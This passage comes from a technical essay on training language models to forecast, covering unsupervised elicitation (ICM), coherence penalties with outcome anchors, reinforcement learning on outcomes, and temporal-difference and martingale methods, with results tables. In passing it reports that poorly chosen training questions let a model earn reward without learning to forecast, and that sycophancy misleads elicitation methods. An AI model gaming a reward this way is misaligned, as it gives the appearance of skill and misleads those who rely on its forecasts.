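
Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, preferring those with logical links to examples that already have labels, and gives it the label the model finds most probable.
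3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by some amount Δ, it still accepts with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T gradually decreases.

The last rule lets the search recover from a poor start. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the beginning, when T is 10, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps. The search can also revisit earlier labels. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

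They then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models trained on other labels and that of contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
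| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, so their labels would have been a poor measure of the model's ability. The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding, although the judge was another Claude model.

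Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy only moderately on the common misconceptions, but on the comparisons between responses, the search then almost always gave everything the same label. The researchers conclude that the rules mainly block degenerate solutions and that mutual predictability contributes most to the results. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, however, one person who replicated the method reported that consistency seemed to matter much more.

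### Where the method finds the wrong concept

As mentioned earlier, ICM failed to discover a preference for poems about the sun, because it can find only concepts that are already salient in the pretrained model. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei had more success applying it to moral judgements, which pretraining text covers at length. On three datasets, ICM outperformed both the pretrained models and chatbots.

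A more worrying failure, which also affects contrast-consistent search, occurs when another concept is easier to find than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this by adding distracting features to maths problems. Grammatical tense changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 2 percentage points and punctuation by less than 5, but most methods lost more than 10 points when the distraction was sycophancy. The researchers also suspected from their results that political leaning stands out more to a model than factual correctness does. A forecaster with that tendency could give consistent but partisan answers to every question about an election.

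The mistakes in ICM's labels may also be hard to notice. Models learned better from these labels than from labels with the same number of random errors. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in the labels follow a pattern that the model would repeat on new examples.

### Existing knowledge or new knowledge

These experiments may mean that training without answers only draws out what a model already knows. He et al. tested this by training a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, and rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. Only three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

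The same researchers selected 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong. After 100 steps of training the model to match its majority vote, the vote was still wrong on all 32, but the model had improved on other competition problems. It can't have learned this from the wrong answers, so the training probably made it better at using methods it already had, such as carrying a solution through to the end.

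The results of Zuo and colleagues seem to conflict with this. After training on AMC, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a single attempt was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. A model that only became more certain of its original leading answers would have done no better than that vote. Training on one benchmark also improved performance on others.

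These findings are compatible, because in mathematics a model can reach new answers without new information. If practice on some problems makes its reasoning more reliable, it can solve others that it used to get wrong, and later votes will produce better labels. These answers all follow from the problems and from methods the model had already learned, though one could still call them new knowledge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* makes the related point that in ICM and similar methods, the step that increases coherence needs no labels, but the training as a whole is semi-supervised because it starts from a pretrained model.

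A trainer can add information by checking answers outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to overturn popular wrong answers, whose share of the vote would otherwise grow each round. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models checked their own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Accuracy rose much more than it did with a reward for confidence. A trainer has no comparable way to check a forecast about a treaty in 2050.

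### Forecasting questions that resemble the successful cases

Agreement worked best when the model had all the information it needed and its mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. Some forecasting questions contain steps that meet both conditions. For example, if a treaty has a 3% chance of being signed in any given year, its chance of being signed within 24 years is 1 − 0.97²⁴ = 52%. A model that usually gets this right could benefit from comparing its attempts. Other examples are Potash's invented cases, where the evidence determines an exact probability, and questions about how often similar treaties succeeded, if the model has read about them but doesn't always recall them.

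Agreement can't show whether 3% a year is the right figure. If every attempt relies on the same outdated account of the negotiations, they will all err in the same direction, as when a 60% majority favours the wrong answer. Most long-range questions about politics and technology depend on judgements like this one.

A trainer could at least avoid false certainty by rewarding each attempt for being close to the average probability instead of holding a vote. Suppose the model gives the treaty 30%, 40% or 50% equally often, and the true chance is 60%. Training it to say 40% every time would reduce its average squared distance from the truth from 0.047 to 0.040. The remaining 0.040 comes from an error that all the attempts share, and more attempts wouldn't reduce it.

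## Adding questions with known answers

Training on known outcomes can correct a mistake that all of a model's attempts share, which rewarding coherence or agreement cannot do. Several researchers therefore train for both accuracy and coherence. They score accuracy on a set of questions with known answers, called an anchor, and reward coherence on every question, including those about 2050.

### The combined objective

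The trainer minimises a weighted sum of two or three terms:

loss = w₁ × squared error on the anchor + w₂ × violations in all groups + w₃ × squared distance from the original forecasts

The last term is optional. It discourages the model from moving answers that no outcome constrains.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that treaty talks will open on schedule and a 50% chance that they won't. The talks open on schedule, and the trainer scores only the first answer. If all the weights are equal and both answers can move freely, the coherence and distance terms alone would give about 57% and 47%. Adding the accuracy term gives 74% and 38%. The second answer falls by another 9 points, even though the trainer never scored it, because the coherence term ties it to the first. A single event doesn't show that 60% was too low, but over many questions such corrections push the answers towards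 the frequencies of events.

The anchor also distinguishes between forecasters that earn the same coherence reward. In the earlier example of a town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster that always says 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21, and the one that says either 50% or 10% has 0.17. The daily difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.165, so after roughly 70 independent days the expected gap is twice its standard error. Fewer than a hundred outcomes can therefore be enough to identify a forecaster that only knows base rates, although training a better one takes more.

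### Coherence training on factual statements

Dragonevskiy tested the combination on small language models in September 2026, using factual statements rather than forecasts, such as comparisons of mountain heights. He wrote down his criteria for success before each main experiment, but he kept the files himself instead of depositing them with an outside registry. The paper is a single-author preprint without external peer review.

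His first experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four control runs trained only on facts with known answers. Four other runs added a penalty equal to the arbitrage profit a trader could make by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. No term scored the accuracy of the statements in those bets. The second experiment added such a term. The table gives averages over the runs.

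| | Untrained model | First control | Coherence penalty | Second control | Penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72–73% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated violations on negations, but in two of the four runs accuracy fell to chance on the chains, where the model has to combine several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, both among the degenerate solutions listed earlier: the answers either settled at 50% or became extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth. Judging by the reported average and spread, every run still got at least about 70% of the new facts right, so a trainer who checked only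 facts like those in the anchor could have missed much of the damage.

The second experiment used squared error to score the statements in the bets whose truth was known, and scored their negations against the opposite answer. Eight of ten runs stayed sound, the number Dragonevskiy had required in advance. Of the other two, one was clearly worse and one missed the 85% threshold on the chains by one point. Accuracy on new facts was about the same as in the control runs, so the coherence penalty neither measurably reduced accuracy nor clearly improved it.

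Dragonevskiy attributes the recovery to the anchor, but he also changed two other things. He reduced the weight of the coherence penalty from 1 to 0.3, and he kept the best version of each model, judged every 200 steps by its accuracy and coherence on held-out questions. Four further runs with the anchor and the full weight of 1 also did well, reaching 95% on the chains, so the lower weight isn't needed to explain the recovery. But he still kept the best version of each model in those runs. Shafayat and colleagues avoided a collapse in majority-vote training just by stopping training at the right time, and keeping the best version may have had a similar effect.

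In a later experiment with the anchor but no penalty, the average profit on negations was 0.118, compared with 0.282 in the control runs and 0.0015 with both terms. The anchor helps with negations because scoring a statement as true and its negation as false already teaches the model the rule that connects them. Across formats, the anchor alone didn't reduce the profit, which was 0.137, compared with 0.116 in the control runs. Only the penalty reduced it, to 0.041.

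Projecting the untrained model's answers raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases, where making the two answers agree sometimes moved an answer that was nearly a guess further from the truth.

Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to act as the trader. It had to divide its stake between four genuine bets and four decoys based on false logical relations, without being told which was which. It learned to put 75% of the stake on the genuine bets, and the forecaster trained against it became as coherent as one trained against the best possible trader. However, the program that calculated the profits used information about which relations were valid, and for questions in ordinary language someone would first have to establish which ones are.

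The main results also held for Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. In six runs with both terms, the average profit across formats halved, and accuracy on facts was 82%, compared with 78% for the control. One run didn't meet the stability criterion.

### Larger models and false confidence

The same settings were less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. Violations on negations disappeared and the profit across formats roughly halved, but one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. In a follow-up, Dragonevskiy halved the penalty's weight in two runs and raised the anchor's weight in two others. None of the four collapsed, but that is too few runs to show that the problem is solved. A trainer would also need known answers to check whether a given setting works.

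The 7-billion-parameter model had looked almost perfectly coherent before this training. To find out why, Dragonevskiy measured how far each answer was from 50% by subtracting its entropy in bits from 1. An answer of 50% scores 0, 70% scores 0.12, and 99% scores 0.92. The larger model scored close to 1 on almost everything, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored between 0.3 and 0.7. A model that is certain about every statement can easily satisfy many coherence rules, so part of the larger model's apparent coherence was overconfidence.

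This certainty produced large violations on subjects the model didn't know well, though an average over all subjects hid them. The median profit was zero on capitals and on who was older, but it was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of answers. The model was often almost certain of two things that couldn't both be true.

A trainer could detect false confidence without any outcomes by asking about invented people and objects, where the honest answer is often 50%. SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, gave much more confident answers about real things than about invented ones. However, this test wouldn't expose a model that is confidently wrong only about real events.

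### Reconciling forecasts of real events

Yuan and colleagues applied the combined objective to ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions taken from prediction markets and from datasets such as economic statistics. They didn't retrain the forecaster. Instead, they trained a second, smaller model to revise its answers, in these steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one: its negation, sometimes a set of alternatives that completes a partition, and a chain of events in which each implies the next.
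2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasoning.
3. The smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions in the group with their probabilities and reasoning.
4. It gives a revised probability for each question, which the researchers read from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word.

The training loss gives almost equal weight to three terms. The first is the Brier score on the original questions, which have outcomes. The second is a coherence term that sums, over the whole group, the squared violations for negations and partitions and the unsquared violations for chains. The third is the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, also over the whole group.

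A faulty relation could teach the model to make good forecasts worse, so a language model also checked the generated groups. It rejected 35 of 404 partitions but very few of the other groups. The researchers reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no mistakes.

They trained on questions that resolved before March 2026 and tested on 1,587 released between May and July. Revising the forecasts improved their Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. The table compares the full method with simpler alternatives and with versions that omit parts of it. Negative changes are improvements, and the last column gives the p-value for the difference in Brier score from the full method.

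| Method | Brier score | Violations on negations and partitions | Violations on chains | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% | – |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% | 0.21 |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers coherent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | 0.0006 |
| No coherence term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% | 0.70 |
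| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% | 0.78 |
| No reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% | 0.0002 |
| GPT-5.1 as the revising model, untrained | −5.8% | −18% | −2% | 0.17 |

### What coherence contributed

The coherence term made the answers more coherent but not measurably more accurate. Without it, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, slightly more than with it. The p-value of 0.70 for this difference implies an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points either way, so the term could have increased the improvement by as much as 1.5 points or reduced it by a little over 2. Yuan and colleagues conclude that each ingredient is necessary for improving coherence and accuracy together. This result is compatible with their conclusion, but their experiment provides no evidence that the coherence term is needed for accuracy alone.

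The related questions had little measurable effect on accuracy either. The smaller model did nearly as well when it read ten separate attempts at the same question as when it read attempts at related questions. The reasoning mattered far more, since without it the improvement was 2.7%, about the same as projection achieves using the probabilities alone.

Projection's 2.8% improvement is the best available estimate of what coherence achieves by itself, and it is about 30% of the full 9.3%. But we can't attribute that share of the 9.3% to coherence, because the version without the coherence term achieved the full improvement. That version could correct some of the same errors by reading the forecasts together, and its violations fell by 37% to 52%.

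The reasoning helps because it shows which answer to trust. Yuan and colleagues imagine two related election forecasts, one based on the nomination process and the other on the economy and the polls. A model that reads both arguments can combine their evidence, while projection can only average the two numbers. Without extra training, GPT-5.1 improved the forecasts by 5.8% when it reviewed the arguments this way. The fully trained method did better, but the difference isn't statistically clear. Much of the gain may therefore come from reviewing the evidence a second time, with outcome training adding to it.

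The Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions, so they could miss a benefit to the generated ones. GPT-5.1 did worse on the negated questions than on the originals, with a score of 0.176 against 0.152. Based on the published averages, enforcing only the negation rule would give both questions in a pair the average of the two scores minus a quarter of the average squared violation, or (0.152 + 0.176)/2 − 0.047/4 = 0.152. The dominance theorem guarantees an improvement for the pair, but nearly all of it would go to the negated questions, so someone who asks only the original question would see almost no benefit.

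Yuan and colleagues never removed the accuracy term or the distance term from the loss, so their results don't show what the method would do without outcomes. In the closest comparison, GPT-5.1 was told to make the answers coherent without seeing the reasoning, and it made the forecasts 4% worse.

### Training on outcomes alone

Training on outcomes improves forecasts considerably without any coherence term. The table gives Brier scores before and after training in three projects. The projects used different test questions, so scores are comparable only within a row.

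| Project | Model | Training questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 14B | about 100,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | Qwen3.8-27B | 1,024 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| Thinking Machines | GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 0.205 | 0.153 |

In the 2025 experiment, the score after training is for the average of seven runs, but a single run of a similarly trained model scored 0.192. Prices on Polymarket, the prediction market that supplied the test questions, scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the market.

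The 2026 experiment shows that training on outcomes provides a benefit that agreement between attempts doesn't. On Metaculus questions, taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model improved its score only from 0.247 to 0.239, while training on outcomes improved it to 0.179 with a single answer.

The last two rows come from *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by the AI company Thinking Machines. Most of the improvement came during the first pass through the 1,024 questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 on the test, and always giving the base rate from the training questions would score 0.229, so both trained models had learned more than the base rate. At the start, 1.4% of GLM-5.3's answers were in an invalid format and received the worst possible score. Fixing the format accounts for about 0.01 of its 0.05 improvement, and that part doesn't reflect better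 forecasting.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an agent that searches for its own evidence, using about 2,100 questions. The most reliable gains were in calibration and in the share of questions answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the model became much better at distinguishing events that will happen from events that won't.

*Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper by Chandak and colleagues, reports that training on their generated news questions without careful selection made forecasts worse. Chandak and colleagues kept only 7% of about 745,000 candidate questions. One common fault was that a question's wording revealed its answer, so the model could earn the reward without learning to forecast.

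Researchers are still unsure how well these gains hold up in other settings. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that no one has tested Chandak and colleagues' model in expert tournaments or with real money. The forecasting developer Mantic writes in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, that the most successful tournament systems so far have combined general-purpose models with good information gathering. As far as Mantic knows, no one had trained those models specifically to forecast.

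Outcome training alone can achieve this much, so a fair test of the combined objective has to compare it with outcome training on the same questions. Yuan and colleagues did this by removing the coherence term, and found no difference in accuracy. However, they had outcomes for the kind of question they scored, and coherence training is meant for questions that have none.

### How far logic carries a known answer

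A known answer can sometimes settle a related question that has no outcome yet. For example, a treaty signed by 2040 has also been signed by 2050, so a "yes" to the 2040 question settles the 2050 question, and a "no" to the 2050 question settles the 2040 question. A "no" for 2040 or a "yes" for 2050 leaves the other question open.

| Known answer | What follows |
|---|---|
| A is true | B is true |
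| A is false | Nothing about B |
| B is true | Nothing about A |
| B is false | A is false |

A partition behaves similarly. If the next round of talks took place in Geneva, the probabilities for Vienna, Oslo and Doha must all be 0%. If it wasn't in Geneva, the probabilities for the other three cities must add up to 100%, but they can be split in any proportions.

If a trainer used the answer to A to label B, every label would be yes, so the sample would be biased, as it is with questions that resolve early.

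Reliable probabilities constrain related answers even less. Suppose the trainer trusts a forecast of 60% for A and 70% for C, the talks resuming by 2030. Any probability from 30% to 60% for "A and C" is then coherent. It can't exceed 60%, the smaller of the two forecasts, and it can't be below 30% because the forecasts add up to 130%, so A and C must overlap by at least 30 points. A precise answer requires a conditional probability. If C has an 80% chance given A, then "A and C" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. But the 80% is itself a forecast, and a coherence reward would spread any error in it to the answer for "A and C".

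For larger groups, a linear program can find the lowest and highest probability that coherence allows. Dragonevskiy restates a result by Peter Walley that extends this to probabilities given as ranges. If we know only that A is between 55% and 65% and C is between 65% and 75%, then "A and C" can be anywhere from 20% to 65%.

The constraint also weakens as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Suppose a conclusion follows from ten premises, each with a probability of 97%. In the worst case, the 3% chances of failure never overlap, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 70%. With 34 such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The highest coherent probability is 100% in both cases, because the conclusion might be true for another reason. Logic could therefore barely constrain a forecast about 2050 that depends on many intermediate events, even if the trainer had reliable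 probabilities for each of them.

### From short-range anchors to long-range questions

Logic links an anchor only to closely related questions, so most of its effect on long-range forecasts has to come from generalisation. Training on short-range questions may teach a model habits that also help with long-range ones, such as starting from base rates or avoiding unjustified certainty. But the anchors in current experiments cover very short periods, no more than several weeks in Turtel and colleagues (2026). When *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) evaluated questions from the datasets in ForecastBench, only the resolution dates 7, 30 and 90 days ahead had passed.

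Two forecasters can agree on every short-range question and still disagree about 2050. Suppose both give a treaty a 3% chance of being signed in each of the next three years. After that, the first expects the rate to stay at 3% a year, while the second expects it to fall to 0.5%. Both give a 9% chance of signing within three years, but the first gives a 52% chance of signing within 24 years and the second gives 18%. Both sets of forecasts can be perfectly coherent, and they get the same score on an anchor that covers only the first three years.

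The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, produced a similar result with human forecasters. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on such questions and beliefs about existential risk. Selecting the people who did best on the near-term questions therefore wouldn't have told us whether to believe the high or low estimates of risk. Short-range accuracy may still be related to long-range accuracy, but we can't tell yet because no one knows who is right about the long-range risks.

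The tournament also shows how a short-range anchor could reward a model for predicting that little will change. Simple rules, such as extrapolating a trend, did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting little change is often right over three years, but it could be badly wrong over thirty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) likewise describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive.

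The evidence from trained models is indirect. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones (higher is better). GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 and 57.4. The trained model was better overall but worse on long horizons. This compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training horizon.

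Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, studied how the training horizon affects models that predict a physical or mathematical system step by step. They prove that solutions learned on long horizons also work well on short ones, while solutions learned on short horizons give worse long-term predictions. But long-horizon training is harder, because small changes in the parameters can cause large and irregular changes in the error. These results don't apply directly to a language model answering questions about politics, but they are a reason not to assume that short-range skill will transfer to long-range questions.

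Which training groups contain questions with known answers may matter as much as the time horizon of those questions. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, every group contained a question with an outcome, so the coherence term could pass some information from that outcome to the other questions in the group. A group of questions about 2050 would contain no outcomes. Dragonevskiy's first experiment is closer to that case, because it scored accuracy on one set of facts and only coherence on the statements in the bets. Half of its runs collapsed.

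Researchers could test transfer on questions that have already resolved. They would use outcomes up to 30 days ahead as the anchor, train only for coherence on questions 90 days ahead or more, and then score those forecasts against the hidden outcomes. Comparing the results with those of a second model, trained on the same anchor without the coherence term, would show whether coherence training had improved the forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2026) identifies leaks of later information as a common flaw in such tests, so researchers would also have to prevent them. A good result at 90 days would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to questions about a treaty deadline in 2050, which is about a hundred times further away.

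## Coherence over time and between hypotheses and evidence

An anchor of short-range questions can improve forecasts about 2050 mainly through generalisation. Some laws of probability provide a more direct link, connecting a distant forecast to the same forecaster's later forecasts, to intermediate events, and to the hypotheses that explain the data so far. All of these links still need information from outside the forecaster.

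### Forecasts on successive dates

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance today that a treaty will be in force on 31 December 2050, and it expects relevant news tomorrow. It thinks there is a 25% chance that the news will be good and raise its forecast to 70%, and a 75% chance that its forecast will fall to 30%. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, the same as today's forecast. This is always true for a coherent forecaster that updates on evidence. If it expected tomorrow's forecast to be 50% on average, it would already have a reason to say 50% today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

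A single change in a forecast can't break the rule, because surprising news may move a forecast a long way. A trainer has to test whether the changes average zero across many questions. If forecasts of 40% rise by an average of 5 points over the next month, they should have started at 45%.

A forecaster that never changes its forecast passes this test until the outcomes arrive. If it forecasts 40% every day until the end of 2050, every change is zero. On the last day, the outcome replaces the forecast, which jumps up by 60 percentage points or down by 40. Over many such questions, these jumps average zero only if 40% of the questions resolve yes, so at that point the test is an ordinary test of calibration. Before then, it can't show whether 40% was the right level, and a forecaster that moved up or down a point each day on a coin toss would also pass.

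Questions that can resolve early are a little more demanding. A forecaster that gives the treaty a 3% chance of being signed in any year should give a 51.9% chance of a signing within 24 years. After a year without a signing, it should lower this to 50.4%, because only 23 years remain. The expected forecast after one year then equals the original forecast: 0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 50.4% = 51.9%. A forecaster that stayed at 51.9% after a year without a signing would break the rule unless it had considered a signing impossible that year. Outcomes in the early years also test the 3% figure, but only for those years.

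### Training earlier forecasts on later ones

Temporal-difference learning turns this rule into a training method. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, credit the error that it reduces to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton. Each forecast moves part of the way towards the next one:

new pₜ = pₜ + α(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the forecast on date t, and α is the step size. On the last date, the outcome (1 or 0) replaces the next forecast.

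Suppose all treaty negotiations go through an opening stage, a draft and a final text, and 80% of them end in a signing. A forecaster starts by giving a 50% chance of a signing at every stage. In each round of training, its forecast at each earlier stage moves halfway towards its forecast at the next stage, and its forecast at the final text moves halfway towards the actual rate of 80%.

| Round | Opening | Draft | Final text |
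|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 65% | 76.3% |

With more rounds, all three forecasts approach 80%. The correction starts at the final text, where the outcomes are, and spreads backwards one stage per round. Without outcomes, the forecasts would all stay at 50%, since they already agree with one another.

This is useful for long-range questions because a trainer doesn't have to wait for each negotiation to end. Once completed negotiations have made the final-text forecasts accurate, a new negotiation provides a useful target as soon as it has a final text. For the 2050 treaty, a trainer could freeze a news archive in January and again in June, and train the January forecast towards the June one. The June forecast includes outside information from five more months of news.

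However, the forecaster's own estimate determines how much that news should change the probability. If it wrongly raises its forecast after every summit, this training will also raise its forecasts before summits. Only outcomes can correct this mistake, and questions about 2050 don't have outcomes yet.

### Small inconsistencies and large errors

Even where outcomes exist, forecasts that nearly agree from one date to the next can be far from the truth. If a forecaster is 20 points too high in both January and June, the two errors cancel when we compare the forecasts.

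Fujimoto and colleagues studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a value function predicts the total reward that a system will collect. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. The value now should equal the next reward plus γ times the expected value at the next step, a relation called the Bellman equation. The difference between the two sides is the Bellman error, and it depends on the errors in the values themselves:

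Bellman error = error now − γ × expected error at the next step

With γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 1 have a Bellman error of only 0.01. Values that are too high or too low by 1 at random are equally far from the truth, but their average absolute Bellman error is 1. We can treat a probability forecast as a value function with γ = 1 and a single reward, given at the end if the answer is yes. An error that stays the same from date to date then cancels out of the Bellman error at every step except the last.

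Inconsistencies can also add up, because the error in today's forecast is the sum of the expected inconsistencies at every later step, including the step from the last forecast to the outcome. If each year's forecast is 1 point higher than the expected forecast for the following year, a forecast made 24 years ahead is 24 points too high. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

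When transitions are missing from the training data, a value function can satisfy the Bellman equation on all of that data and still be wrong by any amount. Consider a system that moves from one state to another and never receives any reward, so both true values are zero. If the data contains only the move from the first state to the second, a value function can assign C to the first and C/γ to the second, and the equation holds for any C. Every question about 2050 has this gap, because the step from the last forecast to the outcome is missing.

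The researchers tested two training methods on simulated robots. One directly minimises the Bellman error by adjusting both the current value and the next one. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the next value fixed and moves the current value towards it, as temporal-difference learning does. When the training data came from the same controller whose rewards the methods were predicting, the direct method had a lower Bellman error but usually a higher value error.

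The difference was larger when the data came from a noisier version of the controller and so lacked some of the relevant steps. On a simulated humanoid with the noisiest data, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its predictions were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484, but its predictions were off by only 10%.

A trainer who wants consistent forecasts should therefore choose carefully which forecast to adjust. If a forecaster says 40% in January and 60% in June, moving both forecasts to the midpoint gives 50% for both dates, and the June forecast loses half of the change that the news caused. Holding the June forecast fixed keeps that information. Consistency can still be a useful objective when the data is complete. On data from the controller itself, the direct method was reasonably accurate, and among value functions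 trained by the same method, lower Bellman error was associated with lower value error.

### Repeated answers instead of successive dates

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models towards the martingale property across repeated answers rather than across dates. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Its own answers add no new information about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction.

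On commonsense questions, the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the researchers added to the prompt a few "seed" answers sampled from the model in the ordinary way. They also removed the drift by training with a loss that pulls the average prediction for an early answer towards the average prediction for a later one, up to six answers ahead. As in temporal-difference learning, the later prediction is a fixed target. The loss doesn't use correct answers.

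After this training, the drift was much smaller in both models they tested, and accuracy hardly changed. With five seed answers, the trained Llama model was within about one percentage point of the original model's accuracy on each of three benchmarks. The table shows its Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Exam questions (TinyMMLU) | School science (AI2-ARC) | Commonsense (CSQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
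| Original model, asked once | 0.563 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| Original model, repeated answers with five seeds | 0.509 | 0.328 | 0.432 |
| Trained model with five seeds | 0.512 | 0.287 | 0.330 |

The trained model scored better than the original model asked once, which was often overconfident. But on exam questions the improvement doesn't come from the training, since the original model did just as well when given seed answers. Kim and colleagues report that less drift didn't always mean better calibration. They describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that their method stabilises incorrect beliefs as well as correct ones.

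This experiment also lacks the main advantage of training on later forecasts, which is that they rest on more evidence. A model's tenth answer rests on no more evidence than its first. When the original model answered the commonsense questions repeatedly without seeds, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 78% when it answered once. Some of this difference may come from the longer instructions, but the result gives no reason to trust the later answers more.

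### Splitting a distant question into branches

A forecast for 2050 can also be checked against forecasts involving an earlier event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that treaty talks resume by 2030, an 80% chance that the treaty is signed by 2050 if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. By the law of total probability, the rule that Potash tested, its overall forecast for a signing by 2050 must be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

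A trainer can score the forecast about the talks at the end of 2030. Suppose the talks have resumed by then. The table compares three forecasters that all gave this a 50% chance.

| Signing by 2050, if talks resume | Signing by 2050, if they don't | Original forecast for a signing | Brier score on the talks | Forecast after talks resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.25 | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
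| 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.25 | 30% |

All three are coherent, and they get the same score in 2030. They now disagree by up to 50 points about the signing, but the resumption of the talks doesn't show which of them is right, because it tests only the probability that the talks would resume. The forecasts for a signing if the talks resume will be scored in 2050, but those for a signing if they don't resume can never be scored.

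Testing the intermediate forecast can still remove part of the error. If talks of this kind resume 70% of the time, the first forecaster should have estimated the chance of a signing at 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. Training on many intermediate events could therefore correct an error of 12 points. But if both conditional forecasts are 10 points too high, the forecast for a signing is also 10 points too high, and no outcome in 2030 will reduce that error.

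The size of the possible correction depends on how much the two branches differ. The correction is zero for the second forecaster because the talks make no difference to its forecast. A trainer would choose intermediate events that matter a lot for 2050, but the estimate of how much they matter is part of the conditional forecasts.

A forecaster can find some outside information for those conditional forecasts, such as how often past treaties were signed after stalled talks resumed. To use that frequency for 2050, it has to assume that the same pattern will hold.

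### The Bayesian posterior as a target

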